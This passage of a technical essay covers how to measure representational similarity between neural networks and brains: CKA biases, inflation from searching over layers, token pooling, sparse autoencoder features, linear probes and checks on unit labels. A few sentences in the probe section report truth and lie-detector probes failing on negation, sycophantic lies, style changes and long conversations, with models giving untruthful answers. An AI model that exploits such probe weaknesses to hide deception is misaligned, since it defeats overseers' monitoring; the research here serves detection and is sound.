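Suppose a layer in each of two models varies equally in 100 directions. One direction in each separates positive movie reviews from negative ones, and the models agree on it completely. The other 99 are unrelated between the models. A classifier could tell the reviews apart perfectly from either layer, but linear CKA on a large sample would be only

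0.01² / (100 × 0.01²) = 0.01

Layers can also agree on a grouping that is useless for almost any task. Early layers agreed about random strings because they grouped the strings by their last characters.

In 22 of the 25 brain studies reviewed by López-Cardona and colleagues, the researchers fitted a linear map to predict brain activity from a layer's representations. This measure is closer to usefulness. Such a map can succeed even if the layer and the brain arrange the inputs differently.

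Which layers are most similar also depends on what the inputs have in common. When DeepSeek-V3 and a Llama 3 model received identical English text, Acevedo and colleagues found that the two models' representations predicted each other very well in the first layers, where representations probably still depend mostly on individual words. When DeepSeek-V3 processed sentences and their translations, the best predictions came from central layers. Because translations have little in common except their meaning, researchers studying shared meaning should use them, or images with captions, to decide which layers are most alike.

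Which layers appear most similar across models also depends on the measure used. Wolfram and Schein found that, on web text, a layer's best match in another model was about equally similar at every depth. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) compared features learned from the activations of two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Similarity measured by SVCCA, which compares the main directions of variation, was highest in the middle layers, peaking at 0.73 between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger. The average correlation between matched features was instead highest in the early and late layers.

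### How searching over layers inflates a score

If a researcher compares many pairs of layers and reports the highest score, part of that score is luck. Even if two models are unrelated, some pairs will score above the chance level, and the highest score is likely to rise with the number of pairs.

Gröger and colleagues derived a limit on this inflation. Let μ be the average score of unrelated layers, and let σ measure the size of the chance fluctuations around it. For one pair of layers, they assume that the probability of scoring at least t above μ is at most exp(−t²/2σ²). For M pairs, the probability that at least one does so is at most M times as large. The factor M cancels out when t = σ√(2 ln M), and the probability falls off quickly beyond that point. It follows that

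expected maximum ≤ μ + Cσ√(ln M)

where C is a constant no greater than 3. This holds even if the scores for different pairs depend on one another.

The square root and the logarithm both make the limit grow slowly, as a comparison of two 32-layer models with two 80-layer models shows:

| | 32 by 32 layers | 80 by 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of layers (M) | 1,024 | 6,400 |
| √(ln M) | 2.63 | 2.96 |
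| Expected maximum, if scores are independent and normally distributed | μ + 3.2σ | μ + 3.7σ |
| Pairs expected above a 5% significance threshold by chance | 51 | 320 |

The deeper models have more than six times as many pairs, but the limit on the inflation is only 12% higher. Scores from adjacent layers are correlated, so the effective number of pairs is smaller. If every four consecutive layers behaved like one, the shallower models would have 64 effective pairs and the deeper ones 400, and the expected maxima would be about 2.3σ and 3.0σ above average.

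Whether this matters depends on σ. For the neighbor score with k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, σ is about 0.001 if each input's overlap is independent of the others'. The search would then raise the chance level from 0.010 to about 0.013 for models of either depth, which is small compared with the 0.16 in the original experiment. This helps explain why Gröger and colleagues' correction hardly changed the trend in the neighbor score.

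CKA is more vulnerable because its chance level can differ between layers. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers score about 0.05 if both have a participation ratio of 50, and about 0.33 if both have a ratio of 500. A search over layers would tend to select the second pair, even though the layers in both pairs are unrelated.

Searching for the best-scoring layer can also select an implausible one. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared image networks with brain scans. In a network with random weights, a late layer of 512 units best matched the brain's first visual area, with an RSA score of 0.102, compared with 0.053 for the first layer. The paper suggests that the late layer compresses the image into a space that happens to correlate with the brain signal. It recommends choosing layers in advance on anatomical grounds when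 layers differ in size.

The inflation is a particular problem for claims about scale because larger models usually have more layers. Layer count and parameter count had a correlation of 0.94 across the language models in *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026). Taking each model's best layer could therefore make similarity appear to rise with size even if it didn't.

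### Correcting for the search

One remedy is to apply the permutation null to the maximum itself. Gröger and colleagues describe this procedure for models A and B:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and record the highest.
2. Draw one random order of the inputs. Apply that same order to every layer of model B, and leave model A alone.
3. Recompute the whole table of scores and record its highest value.
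4. Repeat the second and third steps at least 200 times, with a new order each time.
5. Use the recorded maxima to calculate the threshold, the p-value and the rescaled score, as for a single pair of layers.

The shuffled order has to be the same for all of model B's layers because adjacent layers give similar scores. Shuffling each layer separately would remove that similarity. Each shuffled table would then contain more independent chances of a high score than the real one, and the threshold would be too high. At the speed Gröger and colleagues measured for linear CKA, the correction takes about 20 seconds for a 32-by-32 table and about two minutes for an 80-by-80 table.

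A study that reports the highest score across pairs of layers needs to correct that maximum itself, rather than correct each pair and then take the highest score. Gröger and colleagues tested both methods on unrelated artificial models with between 2 and 128 layers. The highest score still rose with depth when they corrected each pair separately, but stayed flat when they corrected the maximum.

The other remedy is to choose the layers on some inputs and compute the score on others:

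1. Divide the inputs at random into two halves, keeping any groups of related inputs together.
2. Compute the score for every pair of layers on the first half, and choose the best pair.
3. Compute the score for that pair alone on the second half.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.

The second half played no part in choosing the layers, so a pair that scored high on the first half by luck has no advantage on the second. This also works when the models are related. Shuffling shows how high the maximum would be for unrelated models, but it doesn't remove the luck in picking the highest of several genuinely high scores.

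The drawback of splitting is that each score uses only half the inputs. For the neighbor score, also halving k keeps the chance level and the scale of the neighborhoods about the same. For CKA, the researcher should use the debiased version or shuffle the second half as well.

The researcher should also report which layers they selected using each half of the data. *Better audio representations are more brain-like* (2025), which compared audio models with brain scans, found that the selected layer was consistent across splits of the sounds for most models. If the layers selected from each half are very different, the data don't show where the models are most similar, even if the average score is reliable.

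Which data to hold out when choosing a layer depends on the claim. The study of creative thinking divided its human subjects into five groups, chose each model's best layer on four of them and scored that layer on the fifth. This guards against choosing a layer that happens to suit particular people. To claim that the result holds for new prompts, a researcher would need to hold out prompts too.

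## Choosing token positions, components and units

After choosing a layer, a researcher still has to choose which tokens, component and units to examine. For a sentence of 60 tokens, a layer of 4,096 units produces 60 vectors, or 245,760 numbers, and several components contribute to them. The choice of tokens alone can change a similarity score fourfold.

### Last token, average or concatenation

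Acevedo and colleagues compared three ways of turning a sentence's tokens into one vector. They took 1,000 to 3,000 sentences of 40 to 80 tokens from novels and gave DeepSeek-V3 the English and Italian versions separately. If the vectors capture meaning, sentences with similar vectors in English should also have similar vectors in Italian.

Their main measure was the information imbalance from the previous section, which is based on how each input's nearest neighbor in one representation ranks in another. Suppose there are 1,001 sentences, and the nearest neighbor in English ranks 50th in Italian on average. The imbalance from English to Italian is then 2/1,000 × 50 = 0.1, compared with about 1 for unrelated representations.

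The imbalance penalizes near misses only slightly. If a sentence's nearest neighbor in English ranks 11th in Italian, the imbalance barely rises, but the neighbor score with k = 10 is the same as if it ranked 900th. The imbalance can also differ by direction. In their example, y = x², inputs with similar x also have similar y, but x = 3 and x = −3 both give y = 9. So x predicts y better than y predicts x, which a symmetric score can't show.

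Before comparing, they dropped the last two tokens of every sentence, which were consistently punctuation, such as a period and a closing quotation mark. Otherwise, two lines of dialogue could be neighbors in both languages just because they end in a quotation mark. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) instead takes each sentence's vector from its final period. That is reasonable if all the sentences end the same way, because the period itself then can't distinguish them, and its vector can still contain information from every earlier token.

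The table shows the highest neighbor score between English and Italian that each of the three options reached in any layer:

| Vector for the sentence | Neighbor score |
|---|---|
| Last token | about 0.1 |
| Last 20 tokens, concatenated | about 0.2 |
| Last 20 tokens, averaged | about 0.4 |

The information imbalance also favored averaging. Acevedo and colleagues conclude that a sentence's meaning is spread over many tokens, so the last one alone misses much of it. Concatenation keeps all the tokens and their positions, so two sentences are close only if they have similar words in the same places. Averaging ignores position, which can shift in translation. For example, two English sentences might both have "sea" five tokens from the end, while "mare" is five tokens from the end in one translation and nine in the other.

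Concatenation also makes vectors very long. DeepSeek-V3 has 7,168 units per token, so concatenating 20 tokens gives a vector of 143,360 numbers. CKA was very high for these vectors in the earliest layers, where the other two measures showed little agreement. The high CKA is probably due to the bias that comes from having few inputs and long vectors.

### When averaging hides the answer

Averaging the tokens' vectors works well for the meaning of a whole text, but badly for information at a single position. After "The capital of Germany is", only the last token's vector has to contain what the model needs to produce "Berlin".

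Suppose a prompt has 40 tokens, and the answer shifts only the last token's vector, by 10 along some direction. Unrelated variation along that direction has a standard deviation of 1 at every token, so the shift at the last token is ten times the noise. Averaging the vectors over all 40 tokens reduces the shift to 10/40 = 0.25 and the noise, if independent between tokens, to 1/√40 ≈ 0.16, so the shift is only 1.6 times the noise. With 400 tokens, the averaged shift would be half the noise and easy to miss.

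Averaging can also remove information about word order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so the averages of their word vectors are identical at the model's input. The averages differ in later layers only because each token's vector there reflects its context.

Huh and colleagues found that the last token worked only when they put the caption into a prompt. The prompt quoted the caption and continued "This is an image of a", so the model's next word had to describe the picture. After a plain caption, the next word could be almost anything. The last token can evidently carry the relevant information if the prompt makes the next word depend on it.

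### Conventions that differ between studies

Published studies follow different conventions, often without testing the alternatives:

| Study | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | Average of all tokens | Class token |
| Gröger and colleagues | Average of all tokens | Class token |
| Wolfram and Schein | Last token | None |
| Acevedo and colleagues | Usually the average of the last 20 tokens | Average of all tokens |

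A neighbor score might therefore be 0.4 in one study and 0.1 in another only because the second study included the first and last tokens in its average.

For images, the class token and the average of the patches can emphasize different content. If a dog covers 20 of a photo's 200 patches and grass covers the rest, the dog's patches contribute a tenth of the average. A class token can give the dog more weight if that helped the model in training. Some models have no class token, so studying them requires another summary.

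Studies also treat extreme values differently. Huh and colleagues don't say whether they clipped values above the 95th percentile before or after scaling each vector to length 1. *Back into Plato's Cave* scales first and then clips. The order matters because clipping after scaling shortens some vectors more than others, so dot products will favor the longer vectors unless the researcher scales them again.

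### How one large coordinate dominates cosine similarity

Researchers clip extreme values because these can dominate cosine similarity, the usual way to find nearest neighbors. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so a single large coordinate can determine most of it. Take three invented vectors in which the third unit has extreme values:

- dog: (3, 1, 60)
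- puppy: (3, 1, 20)
- jellyfish: (−1, −3, 60)

| Pair | First two units only | All three units | Third unit clipped at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog and puppy | 1.00 | 0.9946 | 1.00 |
| dog and jellyfish | −0.60 | 0.9956 | 0.54 |

With all three units, both similarities are nearly 1, and the nearest neighbor of "dog" is "jellyfish". The first two units distinguish dogs from jellyfish but barely affect the similarities. Clipping makes "puppy" the nearest neighbor again.

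If the large unit had the same value for every input, subtracting each unit's average would remove the problem. CKA includes this step but cosine similarity doesn't, so they can give different results on the same data. When the value varies, as it does here, subtraction isn't enough, and the researcher has to clip the unit, rescale it or leave it out.

Clipping can also remove useful information. A cutoff at the 95th percentile of all values changes one value in 20, or about 205 of the 4,096 numbers in a typical vector, which is far more than a few outliers. It's worth computing the score with and without clipping to see whether the conclusion depends on it.

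### Residual stream, attention heads and feed-forward blocks

Most studies of transformers read the residual stream, a running sum that passes through the whole model. Each layer adds two things to it for every token:

residual stream after layer = residual stream before + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention output comes from several attention heads, each of which copies information from other tokens in its own way. The feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately.

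The residual stream shows what information is available at a given depth, including everything that earlier layers added, but it is a poor guide to what a single layer does. Suppose two models' residual streams vary equally in 20 directions before layer 20, and the models match perfectly in all of them. In each model, layer 20 then adds one more direction with the same variance, unrelated to the one added in the other model. For a large sample, linear CKA between the residual streams after layer 20 is 20/21, or about 0.95, but CKA between the outputs of the two layers is close to 0.

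Supporting a claim about what a layer or an attention head contributes requires recording its own output. Searching over individual heads also gives many more chances of a high score. Two models with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer have 1,024 heads each, so there are over a million pairs of heads to compare between them.

### Recording only some of the units

Chun and colleagues showed that recording only a random subset of units makes two representations look less similar than they are, even with debiased CKA.

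Suppose two researchers each record 50 units from the same very large population, with no unit in common. All units have the same variance, and the population's participation ratio, its effective number of directions, is 50. The true CKA is 1, and the squared correlation between two different units averages 1/50, or 0.02.

The numerator of CKA averages squared correlations between one researcher's units and the other's, so it is about 0.02. The denominator compares each set of units with itself. Of its 2,500 pairs, 50 match a unit with itself and have a squared correlation of 1:

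(50 × 1 + 2,450 × 0.02) / 2,500 ≈ 0.04

The score is therefore about 0.02/0.04, or 0.5, even with unlimited inputs. In general, debiased CKA is too low by a factor of about

1 / √[(1 + (γᴬ − 1)/Qᴬ) × (1 + (γᴮ − 1)/Qᴮ)]

where Q is the number of units recorded from each representation and γ is its participation ratio. The table shows the score that this predicts for two perfectly aligned representations:

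| Units recorded from each | γ = 10 | γ = 50 | γ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Chun and colleagues propose an estimator that leaves out the terms that pair a unit with itself, as well as those that pair an input with itself. In the example, the denominator would be the average over only the 2,450 pairs of different units, which is 0.02, and the score would be 1. A small bias remains because the score is a ratio of estimates.

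This matters most for brain recordings, since electrodes pick up only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a region, and researchers can't easily record from many more. Chun and colleagues tested their estimator on two monkeys with about 1,000 electrodes each, spread across early (V1), intermediate (V4) and late (IT) visual areas. They split the electrodes in one area of one animal into two sets, which should represent images in the same way. The older estimators gave scores well below 1 that depended on the number of electrodes, while the new estimator's scores stayed close to 1.

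The correction also changed a comparison with two image classifiers. Relative to the similarity between the two monkeys, the models matched all three areas about equally well. Their best match was weaker in IT than in V1, but the monkeys were also less similar to each other in IT, with a corrected similarity of about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 in V1. The weaker match in IT therefore may not mean that the models are worse at modeling late vision.

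In an artificial network, a researcher can usually record every unit in a layer, so she has the whole population and doesn't need the correction. The bias arises if she keeps only a random subset of units to save memory. With 256 units from each of two layers and participation ratios of 50, debiased CKA would be about 16% too low. The correction doesn't apply if she keeps the units with the largest activations or the main directions of variation, because those aren't random samples.

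### Learned features instead of units

Individual units are often hard to interpret, so many researchers replace them with features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and reconstructs the vector from that list. In the common TopK version, the encoder keeps only the k largest numbers. Each place in the list is a feature, and the decoder assigns it a direction in the layer's activation space. The full set of features is called a dictionary.

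Comparing features could show what two models have in common, whereas CKA measures only how much they have in common. But the features also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features between runs. TopK autoencoders were less consistent across runs than an older type.

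When researchers compare two models by matching their autoencoder features, they need a baseline showing how many features match between two autoencoders trained on the same model. If 25% of features match between the models and 30% match in the baseline, the models may differ very little. Without the baseline, 25% would look like strong evidence that the models differ.

An autoencoder can reconstruct vectors well without learning meaningful features. In a test with known concepts, such as a particular word in the subject position, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* found that TopK autoencoders reconstructed the vectors well but matched the concepts less well than autoencoders trained with the concepts as labels.

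### Dictionaries shared by several models

Researchers can train one dictionary for several models at once instead of matching features afterward. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 512, for example, is meant to be the same feature in all of them. Universal Sparse Autoencoders (2025) encodes each batch of inputs with one randomly chosen model and reconstructs every model's activations from the result. SPARC (2025) adds the requirement that the same features be active in every model. It reports a Jaccard similarity of 0.80 between models on Open Images, a large photo collection.

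Some of that agreement is built in, since the method selects the features jointly. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting each model's encoder select features on its own. The study used four language models of about a billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. These models split text into different tokens, so the researchers divided each text into short windows that all four could represent exactly and read the residual stream at the last token of each window.

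SPARC's feature activations correlated more strongly between models than SharedSAE's with joint selection, but less strongly with separate selection. Switching to separate selection also reduced the variance that SPARC explained in the Gemma model from 63% to 25%. The developers of a competing method made this comparison, but it shows why a shared dictionary needs testing on one model at a time.

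Their own method trains for this by letting a single model select the features half the time. It explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate autoencoders. Each encoder selected 128 features per token, and on average all four agreed on 59 of them. The activations of shared features correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as those of features that were trained separately and matched afterward.

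Other results point to partial agreement. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) maps several models into one space and trains a single autoencoder there. For each of 590 candidate features, it compared the inputs that activated the feature most strongly in different models. The median Jaccard similarity was 0.57, at which two lists of equal length would share about 73% of their inputs. The candidates were selected for the analysis, so the figure may not hold for all 32,768 features in the dictionary.

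Researchers use "alignment" for two different properties of such dictionaries, which *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) calls translation and concept consistency. Translation means that features computed from model A can reconstruct model B's activations. Concept consistency means that the same features are active in both models for the same input.

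Translation can succeed without concept consistency. Suppose a dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and both models represent an input as (1, 1). Model A's encoder activates the first two features and model B's activates only the third. Both codes reconstruct (1, 1) perfectly, but the models share no active features. This can happen because a dictionary usually has far more features than the layer has units.

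Dhimoila and colleagues found that training for one property didn't reliably produce the other. Training for both worked better and required as few as 1% of the inputs to be matched pairs. In another test, people saw images that strongly activated a feature in one model and had to pick the matching set from another model. They did better on features with high alignment scores, so the scores reflect something people can recognize.

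Even a consistent feature may not be the same concept in both models. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) objects that earlier methods align features only by their number in the list, while each model keeps its own version of the concept. The results from Ognev and colleagues give this some support. They scored how closely each feature was tied to the model's input and how strongly it affected the output. Between models, these scores correlated at only 0.52 and 0.48, so models can share a feature and still use it differently. (Whether a feature's label holds on new inputs is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

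Their results also depend on depth. They read every model about 85% of the way through its layers, and the same method gave different results at the halfway point. The number of shared features does not equal the number of shared concepts, since the word "United" alone accounted for two features.

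## Checking on new inputs what a unit or direction represents

Researchers usually label a unit in one model, or a feature that two models share, by looking at inputs. A label such as "dogs" also covers inputs that nobody has looked at, so it depends on the input sample as much as a similarity score does.

### How units and directions get their labels

The most common procedure is to run the model on a large collection of text or images, pick out the inputs on which a unit is most active, and look for what they have in common. Since a sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, a language model now often writes the labels for what they represent. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) recorded feature activations on 10 million tokens of web text and showed a language model 40 short excerpts in which a given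 feature was active. They then tested the resulting label by having a language model use it to tell other excerpts that activated the feature from excerpts that didn't.

The input sample determines which examples a feature's label has to fit, which examples test the label, and which features can be labelled at all. In one autoencoder with about 131,000 features, 15% never became active on the 10 million tokens of sample text, which were split into 256-token passages. On text closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% never became active. Even a large sample can miss the inputs that a feature responds to most. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), a model wrote texts designed to activate 512 features. For 31% of the features, the best of eight texts written for the feature activated it more strongly than anything in a corpus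 of 10 million tokens.

Another procedure starts from the concept. The researcher collects inputs with and without it, such as true and false statements, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart from the model's activations. A linear probe learns one weight per unit and computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the activation vector, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. If the probe is accurate, the researcher may conclude that the direction w represents truth. But the probe will use any difference between the two groups. If most of the true statements were short and most of the false ones long, a direction for length would work nearly as well.

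A probe can also succeed by memorizing which words go with which answer. To detect this, researchers use control tasks, in which they give each word a random label and train the probe on those labels (*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, 2026). A probe that does almost as well on random labels as on real ones provides little evidence about the concept.

### The BERT illusion

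Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the top examples from one dataset can be misleading. They looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model, in several collections of text. A neuron's top sentences within one collection often had an obvious theme, but the theme differed between collections. The same was true of directions that combine many neurons.

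"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activation space. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and each dataset fills only a small part of the space. The sentences farthest along a direction therefore often come from the same region and resemble one another, whether or not the direction has a single meaning.

Suppose one direction tracks how much a sentence is about music, another tracks how much it is about law, and a neuron's activation is

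0.6 × music + 0.8 × law

Suppose a researcher labels a neuron by looking at the sentences in a dataset that activate it most. In a dataset of album reviews, every sentence scores about 0 on law, and the top sentences score 10 on music and activate the neuron at 6, so the researcher labels it "music". In a dataset of court rulings, the top sentences score 10 on law and activate it at 8, so the label would be "law". A sentence about a copyright trial over a song might score 10 on both and activate the neuron at 14, but neither dataset contains such a sentence.

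Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of direction. Global directions have the same meaning for all text, dataset-level directions keep their meaning only within one dataset, and local directions keep theirs only in a small region of the space. A researcher who looks only at top examples from a single dataset can't tell which kind they have found.

### How features depend on the autoencoder's training data

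Sparse autoencoders reduce the problem of units with several meanings. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found that randomly chosen features of Claude 3 Sonnet were much easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. But the features also depend on a second sample of inputs, the data used to train the autoencoder. An autoencoder has a fixed number of features, so it learns the ones that help most in reconstructing activations on that data.

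*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* gives an example from Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Earlier work had identified a direction in chat models related to refusing requests. An autoencoder trained on general web text couldn't rebuild this direction from a few interpretable features, while one trained on chat data did much better. A researcher with only the first autoencoder might have concluded that the model had no clear representation of refusal.

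In image models too, what an autoencoder's features capture can depend on its training data. *SAeUron* (2025) used autoencoder features to make an image generator unlearn artistic styles. When the autoencoder had trained on only half of the styles, unlearning accuracy was 99.76% for those styles and 51.00% for the others. The paper presents the lower figure as a success, since the autoencoder had never seen those styles. But the gap also means that a failure to find a feature may only reflect what the autoencoder trained on.

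The obvious remedy is to train the autoencoder on data from the domain of interest. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that autoencoders trained on medical text learned more specific and more interpretable medical features than general-purpose ones did. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders reconstruct well after training on fairly little data, but that separate runs need more data to reliably find the same features.

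Features can also transfer well. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that classifiers generally did better on unfamiliar kinds of images when they used autoencoder features instead of the original activations, though not for a ResNet. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. Some worked across all the datasets tested, but the standard search method failed to find them, which is a good reason to select features using more than one dataset.

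### Probes on new kinds of input

Probes often become much less accurate on data from a new source. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to judge language learners' proficiency from their writing. Performance fell by 37.9% on collections outside the training data, apparently because the probes had learned to use a text's topic and language.

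Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier truth probes failed on negated statements, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). The probes may have tracked something that merely accompanied truth in their training data, perhaps how often words occur together. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" contain the same familiar pair of names, but only the first is true.

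The choice of training data seems to matter more than the design of the probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier linear probes for truth, lying and deception and found that they differed most in the composition of their training data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that a probe trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies and on cases that separate the truth from what the user expects to hear. A probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best individual probe. But that test covered only kinds of data the probe had trained on, so it doesn't show how the probe would do on other kinds.

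Unfamiliar inputs can be ordinary ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations, both of which are common in deployment.

When a probe fails on new inputs, the model may still represent the information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a result in which a change of writing style alone made probes on a 27-billion-parameter model perform no better than chance. It also describes cases where a model gave untruthful answers and the original probes were unreliable, but new probes trained in the same contexts recovered the truth nearly as well as before. Retraining the probe on some of the new inputs can therefore show whether the information has disappeared or only the original direction has stopped working.

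### When the dominant pattern isn't the most important one

A researcher can ask what a whole layer mainly represents instead of labeling individual units, usually by finding the directions in which the layer's activity varies most. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tests whether the features that account for the most variation are also the most important, using networks trained on tasks in which several features were equally important by design.

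In the simplest experiment, a four-layer network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and reported two features through separate outputs:

- **Easy feature:** the value of one particular input.
- **Hard feature:** whether the sum of four other inputs is odd.

The remaining 27 inputs were noise. The network learned both features perfectly, including on new inputs. The researchers then measured how much of the activity in the last layer before the output depended on each feature. They predicted every unit's activation from the feature's value alone and computed

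share of variance = 1 − (squared prediction error / total variance)

The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard feature for only about 5%. A feature that is present in half of the inputs and moves the activation vector by a distance s adds s²/4 to the variance. A tenfold difference in variance means the easy feature moved the vector about three times as far as the hard one.

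A plot of the two directions with the most variance showed two clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no sign of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two directions, the network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy feature but at chance for the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four directions.

The network used the hard feature despite its small share. For each feature, the researchers calculated the difference between the activity predicted with and without it, then added this difference to the network's activations or subtracted it. This let them flip the network's answer about either feature for every test input without changing its answer about the other, and flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change to the activations.

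Part of the gap arises because networks learn easy features earlier. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads the related activity over more directions.

Features present in 10% of the inputs also had a smaller share of the variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Some of this difference may be arithmetic, because a feature that shifts the representation by a distance s in a fraction p of inputs adds p(1 − p)s² to the variance, which is 0.09s² at 10% and 0.25s² at 50%. A researcher can therefore increase a rare concept's share by including more examples of it, without changing the network.

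The bias sometimes favors the harder feature. In one experiment with images, ResNets represented shape more strongly than color, even though they learned color faster. This inconsistency makes it hard to correct for the bias without knowing which features to expect.

A later paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), discusses how this bias affects comparisons between systems. RSA rated some networks trained on the same hard features as less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy features. If easy features dominate most models, they could also explain some of the similarity between models, or between models and brains. The paper also considers the more optimistic explanation that real constraints on learning lead different systems to similar solutions. Sparse autoencoders may have the same bias, because they are trained to minimize squared reconstruction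 error, which gives more weight to features with high variance.

### Four checks on a label

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a demanding standard for saying that a neuron corresponds to the concept "blue". The neuron should be strongly active whenever the word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing its activation should make the model's output more or less related to blue. A list of top-activating examples provides evidence for only a small part of this. The following checks cover more of it:

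| Check | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Sample the whole range of activation | The label fits only the strongest activations |
| Test on a held-out source | The pattern is peculiar to one dataset |
| Add near misses | The unit responds to a broader, narrower or related concept |
| Change the activation | The model doesn't use the information |

The first three checks use samples, so they can't show that a label has no exceptions.

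### Sampling the whole activation range

Suppose a unit in a language model is active on 20,000 of a million texts. A researcher reads the 100 texts with the highest activations, finds that 95 of them mention dogs, and labels the unit "dogs". She then divides the other active texts into three bands and reads 100 from each:

| Activation | Active texts | Share of the sample that mentions dogs | Estimated texts that mention dogs |
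|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| 6 to 8 | 900 | 60% | 540 |
| 3 to 6 | 5,000 | 12% | 600 |
| 0 to 3 | 14,000 | 4% | 560 |
| All | 20,000 | | 1,795 |

The label is right for 95% of the top 100 texts but only about 9% of all active texts, give or take 3 points. If most of the texts it doesn't fit are about vets, kennels and pet food, "pet care" may be a better label.

Templeton and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most because they affect the model's output more. The researcher can allow for this by weighting each text by its activation. If the average activations in the four bands are 9, 6.5, 4 and 1, texts that mention dogs account for about 18% of the total activation, so the original label is still wrong for most of it.

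She also needs to know how often the unit misses a text about dogs. A random sample of texts on which the unit is inactive would help little, because very few of them mention dogs. Starting with texts that do mention dogs works better. If the collection has 3,000 of these, the unit is active on 1,795 of them, or about 60%, and misses the other 40%.

The inputs that activate a feature most strongly may not show everything it responds to. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one feature activated most strongly on texts about nuclear weapons and more weakly on texts about international conflict. Another activated most strongly on texts about the Space Shuttle, but its weaker activations included texts about a "shuttle" unrelated to space and the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*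 (2023) found that about 85% of units in image networks responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range. An earlier study that looked at the highest activations had found this for only 31% of units.

Paulo and colleagues tested how the choice of examples affects labels. Labels based only on top examples were more specific and better at excluding inactive text, but they were less accurate overall, and their accuracy fell faster at lower activations. Labels based on the whole activation range could be too vague. A compromise is to show the label writer both kinds of examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the range. Whichever examples the label writer sees, the test examples should cover the whole range, because a test on top examples alone would have hidden the difference in accuracy that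 Paulo and colleagues found.

### Testing on a held-out source

Labels also need testing on text from a source that wasn't used to write them. If a neuron was labeled "music" based on album reviews, testing it on court rulings would quickly show that the label is incomplete.

Before changing the source, it is worth drawing a second sample from the original one, because the score of an individual label can be very noisy. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in each of two language models under different conditions. They measured reliability as

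reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A reliability of 1 would mean that every feature kept the same score under all conditions. They consider values below 0.5 poor. These are the results for detection, the most stable of their four scores, which tests whether a language model can use the label to recognize activating texts:

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
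|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random sample from the same source | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The average scores did not show this instability. Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources, including Wikipedia and computer code. This may be why Paulo and colleagues found that using the autoencoder's training data made little difference to their scores. An average over hundreds of features can be stable even if the ten best features are different each time.

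A label can score low on a new source because the source contains little that the feature responds to, as when a feature for Python syntax is tested on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor reliability even between two general collections of web text, and differences in subject can't explain why scores changed between random samples from the same source. If a label scores well on repeated samples from one source but badly on another, its score probably depends on the source. If its score varies just as much between samples from the same source, the researcher needs more examples before drawing that conclusion.

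### Adding near misses

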